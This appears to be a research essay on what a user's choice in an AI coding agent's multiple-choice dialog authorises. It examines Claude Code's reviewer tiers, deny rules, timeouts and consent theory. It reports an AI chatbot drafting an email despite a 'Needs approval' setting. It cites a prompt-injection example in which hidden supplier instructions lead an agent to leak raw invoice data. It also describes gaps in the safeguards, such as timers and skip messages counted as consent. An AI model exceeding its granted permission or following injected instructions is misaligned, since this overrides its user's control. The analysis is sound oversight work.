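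The agent could also ask an open question after the user picks an option. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, recommend asking people to explain their answers to some closed questions. They had asked people whether researchers could use data that web surveys collect automatically as people respond, and had explained that they never tracked anyone's browsing. When asked why they had answered as they did, many people said they feared that someone would tamper with their computer. Singer and Couper could not have learned from the yes-or-no answers alone that the reassurance had failed.

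Schuman suggested in 1966 that researchers ask only a random selection of people such follow-ups, to keep the cost down. An agent could similarly ask "Is there anything I should leave alone?" occasionally after a selection. Over many sessions, the replies would show which labels users tend to misunderstand. For a risky action, though, it would make more sense to ask every time, because a random follow-up would miss most of the people who needed it.

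### Comparing the two directly

An experiment could measure how often a selection or an instruction matches what someone meant to let an agent do, which opinion surveys can't show. Programmers would work on copies of projects they know well, so that they care about the contents but can't lose anything. Each would start with the same vague request to clean up old branches. One group would then type how they wanted it done, another would pick from a list the agent wrote, and a third would pick from the list and then type anything the agent should leave alone.

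Before the agent acted, each person would see every branch with its owner and location, and mark the ones they had meant to delete. The researchers could then count the branches the agent would have deleted or kept against the person's wishes. Moving the "(Recommended)" tag and changing the order of the options independently would separate their effects. If 20% of the typing group and 30% of the list group faced at least one unwanted deletion, the experiment would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

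The main difficulty would be finding out what people had meant. Someone who sees a colleague's name on the full list may sincerely believe they never intended to delete that branch, even if they hadn't thought about it. The researchers could ask half the participants to mark the branches before the agent asks its question, but this would prompt them to think harder about their answers. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the apparent mismatch came from people working out their wishes only after seeing the full list.

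## What do developers' rules accept as a user's permission?

An agent that is about to delete branches follows rules its developer wrote in advance, because it can't run an experiment to find out what its user meant. Some of these rules are used to train the model, and others are in the harness or in the instructions to an automated reviewer. Together they determine which words or clicks allow an action to go ahead. Anthropic publishes its rules for Claude Code in enough detail to apply them to the branch case.

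### Judgement, with firm rules for costly mistakes

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its general-purpose models to have. Anthropic published it on 21 January 2026, treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like, and aims to keep its other guidance consistent with it.

Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement in a model rather than give it strict rules. It sees a case for firm rules where mistakes are so serious that people need to predict and check what the model will do, where the model's judgement may be too unreliable, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. All three reasons apply to permission. Deleting a colleague's work is a serious mistake, and a model may misjudge what its user wanted. If an agent accepted any message claiming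 that the user had agreed, attackers would also have a reason to plant such messages in the files it reads.

Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' deeper intentions and not just follow instructions naively. An agent that did this would not take "Delete merged branches" to mean every branch the words could cover if it had reason to think the user meant fewer. But the same principle could lead an agent to decide that the user would surely welcome a tidy server and to clean it up without asking. Anthropic's more specific rules for Claude Code are mostly meant to prevent this.

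Under the constitution, Claude should not undermine people with the proper authority who tell it to stop an action, even when Claude is confident that it is right. But the constitution has no matching principle that Claude should do whatever a user approves. Anthropic states that supporting human oversight doesn't mean obeying every individual user.

### Naming the risky act

In auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer checks whether the user authorised an action or whether the action merely relates to what the user wanted. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction to fix it. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a guide to adjusting the reviewer's rules, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but asking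 it to "force-push this branch" does.

The reviewer applies its rules in four tiers:

1. Hard blocks stop an action whatever the user has asked for. A company might use one to keep its code away from outside code-review services.
2. Soft blocks stop destructive or risky actions unless something in the next two tiers clears them.
3. Exceptions clear particular soft blocks. A company might allow its developers' agents to deploy to a test system that resets every night.
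4. The user's explicit request clears any soft block that remains, provided that their message "directly and specifically describes the exact action".

For many risky actions, Anthropic specifies what the user must have named. These are some of the default rules in Anthropic's guide and in Anthropic's documentation on permission modes:

| Action | What the user must have named |
|---|---|
| Force-pushing, or deleting branches on a server | The destructive operation and its target |
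| Deleting something that stores data and that the agent didn't create in the session | That particular resource |
| Changing where the project's code goes when the agent pushes it | The new destination |
| Opening a pull request in another organisation's project | That outside project |
| Putting material from a sensitive file into a commit or a published package | Both the source and the destination |
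| Committing a change that would leak a secret when an automated system runs it | The effect of running it, not only the commit |

The first rule fits the branch case closely. The programmer's typed request names neither the operation nor the target, and the option "Delete merged branches" names the operation but not the server. "Delete the 23 merged branches on the shared server" would name both. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a user can name a target by describing a group, such as "merged branches", or must identify each branch.

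For these actions, the test is stricter than Dougherty's evidential account, which lets an agent rely on anything it knows about the user. Anthropic's reviewer checks whether the user has described the action exactly enough during the session. Users who did want everything their vague request could cover therefore have to ask again in more detail. That seems reasonable for deleting branches on a shared server, which is hard to undo and takes one more sentence to authorise.

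Even the clearest request can be blocked. Anthropic lets users and companies write "deny" rules. Claude Code applies these rules before the reviewer sees the action, and nothing the user says can override them. If a programmer typed out all 37 branch names and asked the agent to delete them, a company's deny rule against deleting branches would still stop it.

An individual developer can override a company's soft block by adding an exception to their own settings. Anthropic therefore advises companies to use deny rules for anything that must never happen.

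The rules also allow many actions that the user hasn't named. Claude Code may push to almost any branch of the project it is working in, including the main one, unless the user objects or the content of the push breaks another rule. Anthropic has loosened this default in steps. Before version 2.1.203, the reviewer blocked every direct push to the main branch. It then allowed routine ones, and since version 2.1.211 it has allowed pushes to any branch unless the name marks it as a release branch. The same instruction from a user would therefore have authorised different actions before and after these updates.

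Saved rules such as `git *` can let an action through before the reviewer checks it. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all saved rules for shell commands while auto mode is on, so the reviewer checks each command. Its setup tool for auto mode also offers to remove saved rules that let destructive commands through.

### Limits that hold until the user lifts them

A user's wording can be much looser when restricting an agent than when permitting something risky. If the user says "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", Anthropic has the reviewer block any matching action, even one the default rules would allow. The limit holds until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent concludes that the user must have finished reviewing.

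The difference makes sense given the harm each mistake can do. If the reviewer reads "don't push" too broadly, the user has to send another message, but a colleague may lose work if it reads "clean up" too broadly. Users also tend to state limits when they think of a particular danger, so even a short limit can have a fairly definite meaning.

A limit stated in conversation can be lost, however. Claude Code doesn't save it as a rule, so the reviewer has to find it in the conversation each time. In a long session, the harness may replace earlier messages with a summary to save space, and the limit can disappear with them. Anthropic therefore recommends setting any limit the user wants to rely on as a deny rule or as an "ask" rule, which brings up a prompt before the action.

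### Prompts that only a person can answer

Claude Code has a mode that skips permission checks, but some requests still go to the user. According to Anthropic, these include requests to take an action covered by one of the user's ask rules, to use an outside service that a company has set to require approval, or to use a tool that its maker has marked as needing a person. Questions asked through AskUserQuestion also still go to the user, and Anthropic no longer lets that dialog continue without an answer by default.

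Claude Code refuses actions that need a person's answer when nobody can give one. In a mode for automated jobs, it denies AskUserQuestion, the tool for asking the user a question, even if a saved rule allows it. Since 19 October 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog, add-ons to Claude Code (which Anthropic calls mods) have been able to require a person's decision on an action. Approval can then come only from the permission dialog or the application that runs Claude Code, and Claude Code refuses the action if it has no one to ask.

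On 9 November, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that actions taken by a mod no longer bring up a permission prompt, even if the user has an ask rule for them. A user who wrote an ask rule for `git push` may expect a prompt before every push, but a push made by a mod would apparently go through without one. Deny rules still apply to mods. In the same update, mods that Claude writes began to switch on without a prompt in auto mode and in the mode that skips checks.

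Anthropic also had to specify what counts as coming from a person. Claude Code once treated messages from scheduled tasks and other websites' automatic notifications as keyboard input, so in auto mode such a message could approve an action that was waiting for the user's decision. Anthropic described this as a bug and fixed it. For Claude in Slack, the workplace chat service, Anthropic added a card with the answers "Allow once" and "Deny" that is visible only to the person whose approval the agent needs. Everyone else in the conversation sees only that the agent is waiting.

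For some decisions, though, Anthropic accepts only input through the interface, not a typed request. Anthropic notes that asking Claude in chat to change the permission mode doesn't work, so a user who types "switch to auto mode" still has to press a key or use a menu. The agent can't press the key itself, because the reviewer blocks attempts to send keystrokes to Claude Code's own window. Since the mode can't be changed through the conversation, nobody can talk the model into widening its own permissions.

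A keypress can also authorise a single action that the reviewer has blocked. The user selects the action from Claude Code's list of recent blocks and presses R. According to Anthropic, the harness then sends the model a message that it may retry that tool call. The user can instead state what they want in their next message. Since 30 October, Anthropic has let users approve an action from this list only if they can read it in full, so a terminal window too short to show the whole command prevents approval. Informed consent involves this kind of disclosure requirement, though a user can still press R without reading anything.

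Other clicks approve more than the action on the screen. Permission prompts for shell commands may offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and also leaves most later decisions to the reviewer. The first time a user starts the mode that skips permission checks, Anthropic has them accept responsibility for whatever the agent does in it. Accepting responsibility comes close to authorisation in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. But the harness saves the answer and never shows the prompt again, so one click covers every later session in that mode and actions nobody could have foreseen.

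### Does a selection count as a message from the user?

The rules so far cover typed messages, permission prompts and settings, but not cases where the user picks an option that the agent wrote. Neither Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode nor its account of how it built the reviewer mentions answers to multiple-choice questions.

The reviewer's inputs partly indicate whether it would count a click as permission. Anthropic shows it the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls, and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic withholds tool results because a malicious web page or file could use them to influence the reviewer's decision. The user's answer to AskUserQuestion is also a tool result. Unless Anthropic makes an exception for it, the reviewer in the branch case would see the message "clean up old branches" and the command to delete 23 branches on the server,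 but no record that the user had picked "Delete merged branches". It would probably block the command.

Anthropic may well make an exception for the user's answers. The harness can identify which tool produced each result, so it could pass those answers to the reviewer and still leave out everything else. This would matter most after the reviewer blocks an action, when, according to Anthropic, the agent may ask the user directly for permission. Suppose the agent asks "Delete these 23 branches on the shared server?" and the user picks "Yes, delete them". If the reviewer doesn't receive this answer, it has no more reason to allow the deletion than before, and the user's clear and specific yes would have no effect.

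Lifting a limit raises the same problem. Suppose the user typed "wait until I review before deploying", and the agent later asks whether to deploy now. Anthropic's documentation requires a later message from the user to lift the limit. A user who picks "Yes, deploy" would surely think they had lifted it, but the documentation doesn't establish whether a selection counts as a message.

There are reasonable arguments for and against counting a clicked label as the user's own words. The user chose that label over others, but counting it would let the agent's framing reach a reviewer that is meant to ignore it. A sensible compromise would be to show the reviewer the question, all the options and the answer, with the wording marked as the agent's. The reviewer could then apply the ordinary naming rule, under which "Delete merged branches" would not cover the server but "Delete these 23 branches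 on the shared server" would.

Developers can already build something like this in Claude Code by attaching a script, called a hook, that runs after a tool finishes and adds a note for the reviewer. Anthropic has the reviewer read the note as context from the application. The reviewer would then know about the selection, but might not treat it as a request from the user.

Anthropic protects the user's answer from tampering in at least one product. Until 9 November 2026, hooks in cloud sessions of Cowork, its agent for office work, could replace the user's answer to a multiple-choice question, or the plan the user had approved, before the model read it. The model now reads the originals. But Anthropic's published rules don't specify how much the user's choice authorises.

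Typing into the dialog's "Other" row may not help, because that text presumably reaches the model the same way a selection does. For a risky action in auto mode, an ordinary message that names the operation and its target is more likely to count as permission.

### Permission passed on by another agent

When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the second agent's instructions come from software. Anthropic points out that in the second agent's session, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's message would, so every task looks fully authorised. If the first agent turned "clean up old branches" into "delete all merged branches on the server", a reviewer that saw only the second session would see a request naming both the operation and the target.

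Anthropic's Claude Code checks a task when one agent hands it to another, since the reviewer can still compare it with what the user said. It then reviews each of the second agent's actions, and the whole history before returning the results to the first agent. If the last check finds a problem, Claude Code attaches a warning to the results, because the actions have already happened. Anthropic added the handover check after the other two, in version 2.1.178.

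Anthropic also has the reviewer read each message from one agent to another before it is delivered. In the desktop app, a session can send only a limited number of messages to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type something. Anthropic raised that limit from 10 to 20 in November 2026. Anything the user types counts as a sign that a person is still present.

### How other agents and research systems handle permission

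Other systems divide the decision between users and software differently from Claude Code. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set permissions for an agent. To show why individual settings are needed, they give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too permissive for someone who never wants to share their passport.

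They divide each system's work into three stages. First, the user specifies what they want, for example by writing a sentence or a structured rule, or by choosing from a fixed list such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". Next, the system derives an internal rule. It may use the specification as it stands, translate it with a model, or predict a rule from the task when the user has specified nothing. Finally, the system enforces the rule by running ordinary code, having a model judge each action, or asking the user.

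The stages show why the same click can be more reliable in one system than in another. If a user picks "Never" for sending email and ordinary code enforces the choice, the result is the same every time, but if a model interprets the choice, the result depends on how it reads both the rule and the email. Claude Code's multiple-choice questions fit the scheme poorly, because the agent writes the options during the task and they don't correspond to any fixed internal rule.

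Of the 21 systems, 12 are designed to make permissions easier to set, 11 define their rules formally so that software can check them, and 12 enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieves all three. Michael and Roesner think a system could, because several achieve two.

Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others learn from the user's decisions to allow or deny actions but give the user no way to prevent or reverse that learning. They turn a single answer into a standing permission without letting the user choose whether to grant one, whereas Claude Code at least offers that choice with its "don't ask again" option.

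Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026:

| Agent | Who decided on actions | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | The user, but sometimes apparently an automated reviewer | Turn off the automated review without losing the tool |
| Claude Cowork | The user, at least some of the time | Withdraw access to a folder from a session that had it |
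| ChatGPT (chat mode) | The user, for every action that needed permission | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT (agent mode) | The agent | Set permissions, or approve or deny actions, in its remote browser |
| Codex | The user, or an automated reviewer if the user turned it on | Use the reviewer for some tools and not others |

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend towards two extremes, in which users either answer frequent prompts or rely on automated review that they can barely see into or control. Despite the problem with Cowork, the commercial agents did better than the research systems at letting people change permissions over time. Michael and Roesner could see the commercial agents' settings and results but not their internal rules, and these products change quickly.

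In one test with the Claude chatbot, the testers had set an email tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. A record in the browser marked the action as not requiring approval. When the testers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and an unsent draft is fairly harmless. But if the explanation is right, a typed request overrode a setting that plainly meant the user would see a prompt. Choosing "Needs approval" is also a selection by the user, and it ought to hold until they change it.

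Browser agents make these questions harder, because a website offers many actions that the developer never listed. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a browser on a remote computer, opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's chat mode needed permission for the same access. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic lets its Chrome extension visit a website that the user has named, but the reviewer blocks browser actions that could send a page's contents or the user's login details to a different site.

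A separate survey of 18 web agents by Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang, which Michael and Roesner summarise, found that users authorise one interaction but the system then permits much more. For instance, someone might connect an agent to their whole mailbox by agreeing to let it "find the hotel confirmation". The agent would then have technical permission to read every message, though the user had agreed only to a search for one.

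## What if the click was accidental, automatic or never made?

Rules about what an answer permits help only if the user gave the answer. In 2026, users of three coding agents reported that the agent had proceeded before they had answered its question. Others reported that a click they meant for something else had selected an option.

### Sixty seconds without an answer

nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* ("away from keyboard") reports that Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code on 1 July 2026 with a new timer. If the user left a multiple-choice question unanswered for 60 seconds, the agent continued without an answer. Anthropic had not announced the timer, and users shared the name of an undocumented setting that turned it off. A complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports, drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments.

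Anthropic made the timer optional in version 2.1.200, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) dates to 3 July. The dialog now waits indefinitely unless the user turns the timer on. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*, gives the default as "never" and notes that the setting works only in a user's own settings file. A shared project therefore can't impose a deadline on everyone who works on it.

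Some users still encountered the timer after the reversal. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a programmer reports that the agent asked a question and continued without an answer three times on 9 July. The post doesn't state which version the programmer was running, so it may have been one released before the reversal.

The claim that Claude Code "auto-approved actions" is overstated, because Anthropic's release note mentions only multiple-choice questions, and a permission prompt could still have stopped the command that followed. In the branch case, though, the saved `git *` rule had removed that prompt. A programmer who read the three options and went to ask a colleague about the branches could have come back to find them deleted.

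Whether that happened would depend on what the timer did when it ran out, and accounts differ. Tsukuboshi writes that Claude Code adopts whichever option is highlighted. If that were "Delete merged branches (Recommended)", the harness might report it to the model as the user's choice. Other users describe the agent as proceeding on its own judgement, in which case it might have only listed the branches. Anthropic's release note says "auto-continue", which fits both accounts. Tsukuboshi was also describing the later, optional setting, and the July timer may have worked differently. The user hasn't consented on either account, but on the first, the record would also wrongly show that they chose the option.

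An idle timer measures input, and someone reading carefully may not touch the keyboard for a minute. The users most likely to run out of time would therefore include those taking the decision seriously. One Claude Code user reported looking up the answer in documentation on a second monitor and then finding that the agent had moved on. A single dialog can hold four questions, which leaves 15 seconds for each if the user reads them all before pressing anything.

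### What the question was for

Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who built the question tool, apologised on the forum Hacker News and took responsibility for the change. He said users had complained about long jobs stopping unexpectedly at a question, and that feedback inside Anthropic had been good. He accepted that the timer should have been optional and listed in the changelog. He wrote that he hadn't really intended the tool as a safety gate, but that it had "evolved in that direction for some users".

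The designer and the user thus disagreed about the purpose of an answer. If a question only collects preferences, the agent can reasonably choose when nobody replies, but if it asks for permission, the user can withhold that permission by not answering. The timer removed that option for people who had relied on it, including one who had deliberately built stops for permission into their work.

Those users could reasonably treat their answers as permission. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a user who believes a deletion will happen only if they approve it can authorise it by answering the question, whatever the designer intended. But a dialog designed for another purpose may omit details that a proper request for permission would include.

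One user in the discussion with Thariq defended the timer as the right default because models are good enough to proceed and people can correct the work afterwards. That holds for changes that people can reverse, but other users pointed out that an agent may be editing files with no saved copy or managing a remote server. Another defender argued that nobody should rely on an agent's decision to ask a question as their protection against disaster. This is a strong argument, since an agent that doesn't recognise a risk won't ask about it. However, it's a reason to add other safeguards, and it doesn't make an unanswered question count as consent.

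A third commenter proposed separating questions about authorisation, missing information and preference, each with its own rule on timeouts. This seems right, though the agent would then have to classify its own questions correctly. If it treated a question about a deletion as one of preference, it would apply the wrong timeout rule.

### Timeouts in Codex and Cursor

*Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) describes a similar timer in OpenAI's Codex. (Mercer is a pen name used by staff at Aident, which sells software for connecting agents to other services.) When the model asks a question, it can set a time limit, after which the application may answer for the user. Mercer describes Codex selecting an answer after 60 seconds in planning mode. As of 31 July, Codex had no built-in setting to prevent this, and a request for one was still open.

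Because the time limit is part of the model's tool call, the agent that writes the options can also set how long the user has to consider them. Mercer suggests telling the model to leave the limit out, but reports that this works for only some users. A small script that deletes the limit before the question appears is more reliable.

In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a bug rather than a planned timer made the agent continue without an answer. Baillie (2026), in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, reports leaving eight test questions unanswered. The agent moved on from all of them, after waits ranging from 18 minutes to more than three hours. On another occasion it waited only 44 seconds. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. When an idle connection dropped, the software closed the question with an empty result and sent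 the model the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have".

The model receives the same message when a user actually presses "Skip". Baillie reports that agents treated this message as consent, which is especially dangerous before a deletion. Even a real skip would be weak evidence of consent, because someone who skips a question hasn't chosen any of the answers. Cursor also wrote the second half of the message, though a model could easily mistake it for the user's instruction.

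In June, another user's report, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a broken state* (2026), described the same problem. Staff replied that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically. The user then tested a question left untouched, one with a half-typed answer, and one with an option selected but not submitted. The agent received the skip message in all three cases.

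Staff later told Baillie that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting, even if the connection drops. They decided against a separate message for timeouts because a skip should no longer occur unless the user chooses it. That is a good fix if it works, but if some other fault produced a false skip, a model still could not tell it from a real one.

| Agent | What ended the wait | What the agent did | Latest reported position |
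|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A 60-second timer | Continued, though accounts differ on how it chose | Off by default since 3 July 2026 |
| Codex | A time limit set in the model's question | Went ahead with an answer the user hadn't picked | No built-in way to turn it off as of 31 July 2026 |
| Cursor | A dropped connection | Continued as if the user had skipped | Waits for an answer from version 3.10, according to staff |

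The same faults can also keep a user's real decision from reaching the agent. Baillie was still filling in answers when the agent received the skip message, so it never got them. OrchestKit, a collection of add-ons for Claude Code, reports an intermittent problem in which the agent received a message that the user had declined to answer, apparently because of an input bug. Stopping for this reason wastes some time, but an agent that carries on may do something the user was about to forbid.

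Agents can work unattended without treating silence as a yes, and Anthropic avoids doing so elsewhere in Claude Code. When certain other dialogs expire, such as those forwarded to a remote device, Claude Code cancels them and takes no action. Since 6 November, Anthropic has also offered a setting that refuses any action that would otherwise wait at a permission prompt, so the agent can work on something else. Defaulting to no action is harder with multiple-choice questions, because a question like "Which database should I use?" has no answer that means doing nothing. The branch question does have one, "Only list them".

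### Clicks meant for the window

Claude Code runs in a terminal, a text window that people traditionally control from the keyboard. Anthropic added mouse support to its menus, including permission prompts, in a full-screen display mode. Several users in the discussion with Thariq reported that when they clicked on the window just to bring it to the front, Claude Code registered the click as an answer. One wrote that the click had been nowhere near the question, and another said the agent had accepted something before they got to the question.

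These reports come from a handful of users, so they don't show how often this happens or whether the cause was always the same. But they are consistent with a change in what a familiar click does. Someone who had clicked on terminal windows for years to select them had no reason to expect that the same click could approve a command. One user also reported accidentally turning on the full-screen mode when Claude Code offered it.

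An accidental click isn't consent on any of the philosophical accounts. The person didn't intend to permit anything, and bringing a window to the front doesn't communicate permission. Dougherty's host did issue an invitation and was mistaken only about which dog it covered. Someone who clicks by accident hasn't decided to permit anything, so there is no consent whose scope the evidence could settle, however convincing the record of the click.

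An accidental order may still be legally binding, subject to any right to correct errors, because a seller can rely on the order appearing intentional. An agent working for the user has less excuse for relying on an accidental click, because it can ask "You chose to delete the merged branches, including 23 on the server. Is that right?" before it does anything permanent.

### Answers supplied by a program

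When an application built on Claude Code's software needs permission for an action or an answer to a multiple-choice question, the software runs a callback, a function supplied by the application's developer, and the agent pauses until the function returns an answer. Anthropic expects the application to show the request to a user, but a developer could write a function that always returns "allow" or always picks the first option. Hook scripts can also allow an action without any prompt.

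Automatic approval can be legitimate. A company that runs an agent every night on a disposable copy of its project may want a program to approve everything. Whoever set up the program has then given a kind of standing permission, which is only as good as their understanding of what the agent might ask. If the program always picks the first option and the agent puts its recommendation first, the agent is in effect answering its own questions. The model may still receive the same label as it would if a person had chosen.

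In autumn 2026, Anthropic changed several rules about these programs:

- Since 30 October, in Cowork's cloud sessions, auto mode has treated a hook's "allow" for certain connected tools as no answer, leaving the decision to the automated reviewer or a permission prompt.
- On 3 November, Anthropic gave developers the option to block an action if a hook's code fails. Without this option, a crash in the code that was meant to check an action can let it through.
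- On 9 November, Claude Code began to refuse answers to multiple-choice questions in which an application had set an undocumented field called `afkTimeoutMs`. The name suggests a time limit for an absent user, so Anthropic may have wanted to stop applications from bringing back the July timer.

### Messages nobody typed

Text can also be mistaken for a user's answer, as in the auto mode bug that let a scheduled task's message approve a waiting action. Anthropic fixed a related bug in which some background agents received the message "Continue from where you left off" after every automatic update. Anthropic doesn't report that this message approved anything, but an agent that had just asked in plain text whether to delete 23 branches could have taken it as a yes.

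A user who means yes might type the same words that an interface generates automatically, so a model can't tell the two apart from the text alone. The harness has to label each message's source. It also has information that the model may never receive, such as whether an answer came from a key, a mouse, a timer or a script, and how long the question had been on the screen.

### From an input event to a decision

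An interface records input events, such as a keypress at a certain time. To treat one as consent, an agent needs evidence that a person saw the question and meant to answer it. A keypress ten seconds after the options appeared is fairly good evidence, but a mouse click at the instant the window came to the front is very poor evidence, even if the harness sends the model the same label for both.

A person can press the key without thinking about it, as the testers who approved dangerous commands showed. But if the harness can't establish that a person pressed it at all, there is no decision whose scope anyone could interpret. The GDPR similarly doesn't count silence as consent to the use of personal data.

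Suppose the programmer returns to find the branches gone and says, "I never chose that." If the log recorded only the chosen label, no one could tell from it whether that was true. If it also recorded "mouse click, 0.1 seconds after the question appeared", that would be strong evidence for the programmer's claim, and "timer expired" would be proof.

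## Should a selection bind the agent?

A log that proves a person deliberately chose an option doesn't establish what the agent must do in response. People who call a selection "binding" can mean several things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

### Three meanings of "binding"

A selection could be a limit, an order or a transfer of responsibility. The table applies each meaning to a programmer who picked "Delete merged branches".

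| Meaning | What it implies in the branch case |
|---|---|
| Limit: the agent may not go beyond the selection | The agent may not delete unmerged branches, however old they are |
| Order: the agent must carry the selection out | The agent must delete every merged branch, even after finding a colleague's name on six of them |
| Transfer of responsibility: the user answers for the result | The colleague should blame the programmer, not the agent's developer |

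One can consistently hold that a selection limits what the agent may do, but doesn't oblige the agent to do it or make the user responsible for the outcome. Suppose a homeowner picks "Remove the old boiler" from a builder's list of options. The builder may not take out the radiators as well. If he finds asbestos behind the boiler, he may stop work, and he probably should. If he knew about the asbestos when he wrote the list and didn't mention it, the contamination isn't the homeowner's fault for choosing that option.

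Users can also accept responsibility for anything an agent does, as Claude Code users do for the mode that skips permission checks.

A limit is easier to justify than an order because it can't force the agent to do harm. An agent can respect any number of limits at once by doing nothing, whereas an order may conflict with the law, another order or a colleague's interests.

### The case for binding

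Agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, and some of it may contain prompt injections, hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool results as information, not as commands. So a claim on a web page that the user has approved a deletion doesn't give Claude permission to delete anything. A selection deserves more trust because the harness normally creates it from a keypress or a click, which text on a web page can't produce. But this protects only the answer, not the question, which the agent writes after reading text that may contain injections. An attacker can also sometimes manipulate what a dialog shows. The agent can therefore be fairly sure that the user picked an option, but less sure that the user understood it as the agent does.

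Selections also leave a clear record. A log can show which option the user picked and when, whereas people may argue about what "clean up" meant in a typed conversation. Crosley (2026), in *AI Agent Approval Prompts Are Not Authorization*, objects that an approval is only an event, whereas an authorisation is a grant with a defined action, target and duration. Crosley's minimum record has 14 fields, including the exact arguments of the tool call, the rule that triggered the prompt, when the approval expires and what happened afterwards. A log of only the chosen option and the time would fill very few of them.

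A fuller record increases the risk to privacy. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a medical agent capable of a catastrophic error needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate information about patients. They suggest restricting who can read incident records and setting separate retention periods for routine data and evidence that regulators need. A list of branch names raises few such concerns, so privacy is little reason to keep a less detailed record in the branch case.

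Software can enforce some selections without interpreting them. UT Austin's slides on designing agents, *Authorization you build*, recommend that an approval cover one exact effect in one exact state, never a goal, and that the system recheck the conditions just before acting. Suppose a programmer approves the deletion of a branch called `login-fix` at 10:00, and a colleague adds new work to it at 10:04. If the harness compares the branch with the approved version at 10:05, it can detect the change and ask again. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a similar check that ties each approval to the arguments the user reviewed.

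A multiple-choice answer is usually too imprecise for software to enforce directly. "Delete merged branches" is closer to a goal than to an effect, and something has to turn it into a list of 37 branch names before ordinary code can check whether the agent complied. The argument from enforcement therefore works well for permission prompts and for options that come with a fixed list of targets, but poorly for short labels.

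Overriding a choice can also be paternalistic. Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and within their own purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. Anthropic also considers it a fault to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. If the programmer wants to delete every old branch on their own machine, the agent can mention a risk once and then delete the branches.

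An agent that declines to delete a colleague's branches isn't being paternalistic, because it is protecting someone other than the user. Asking whether the user meant what they clicked isn't paternalistic either, unless the agent keeps asking after a clear answer. The charge of paternalism fits best when an agent does more than the user chose, such as deleting branches for the user's own good after the user picked "Only list them". Respect for the user's choices is therefore a stronger reason for an agent not to go beyond a selection than for it to carry out everything selected.

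### The case against binding

The agent whose plan needs approval also writes the approval request. Confident explanations can mislead people into approving harmful actions, according to a 2025 list of risks that Crosley cites from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Crosley notes that a helpful model, as well as a malicious one, can oversell a weak plan or play down its uncertainty. It might offer three versions of the plan it has already chosen and leave out the option of doing nothing.

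This is a good reason to doubt how much a yes covers, but it would be strange to let the agent disregard the answer. The agent could have worded the question well, and if the answer did not bind it at all, it could control both the question and whether the reply had any effect. Reading the agent's words narrowly also gives it a reason to write precise options, since vague ones would get it less permission.

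Users may also not know the consequences of what they pick. Someone might choose "Upgrade the database" without realising that the upgrade will shut customers out for an hour. But someone who typed the same words might not realise it either, and consent here, as in medicine, doesn't require knowing everything. It matters more if the agent knows something the user doesn't, so an agent that has read about the outage in the upgrade notes should mention it before starting. If neither could reasonably have known, it makes more sense to treat the outage as an accident than as something the agent did without permission.

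A user can also approve every step of a task without having permitted the overall result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all unobjectionable, so the user may well click yes. If that click were binding, the user would have authorised sending the raw data, which their original instruction ruled out.

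However, "summary totals only" was also a limit. A yes to a prompt that didn't mention the raw rows gives no sign that the user meant to lift that limit. The example therefore supports holding the agent more firmly to the user's earlier words rather than ignoring selections.

Software can help with this if it tracks where a file's contents came from. In the paper's proposed system, a new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to write it, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive into it. Before a risky action, the system uses that history to classify the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown because the record is incomplete. The strict version blocks violations and unknowns. With one agent, it reduced unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

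Third parties raise a different problem, because the colleague never saw the dialog. Anthropic distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from the people whose interests it should consider, and a colleague is usually in the second group. The programmer's selection can't waive the colleague's objections. But people routinely affect others without asking everyone involved. Few would think an assistant who moves a six-person meeting at the organiser's request needs each person's consent.

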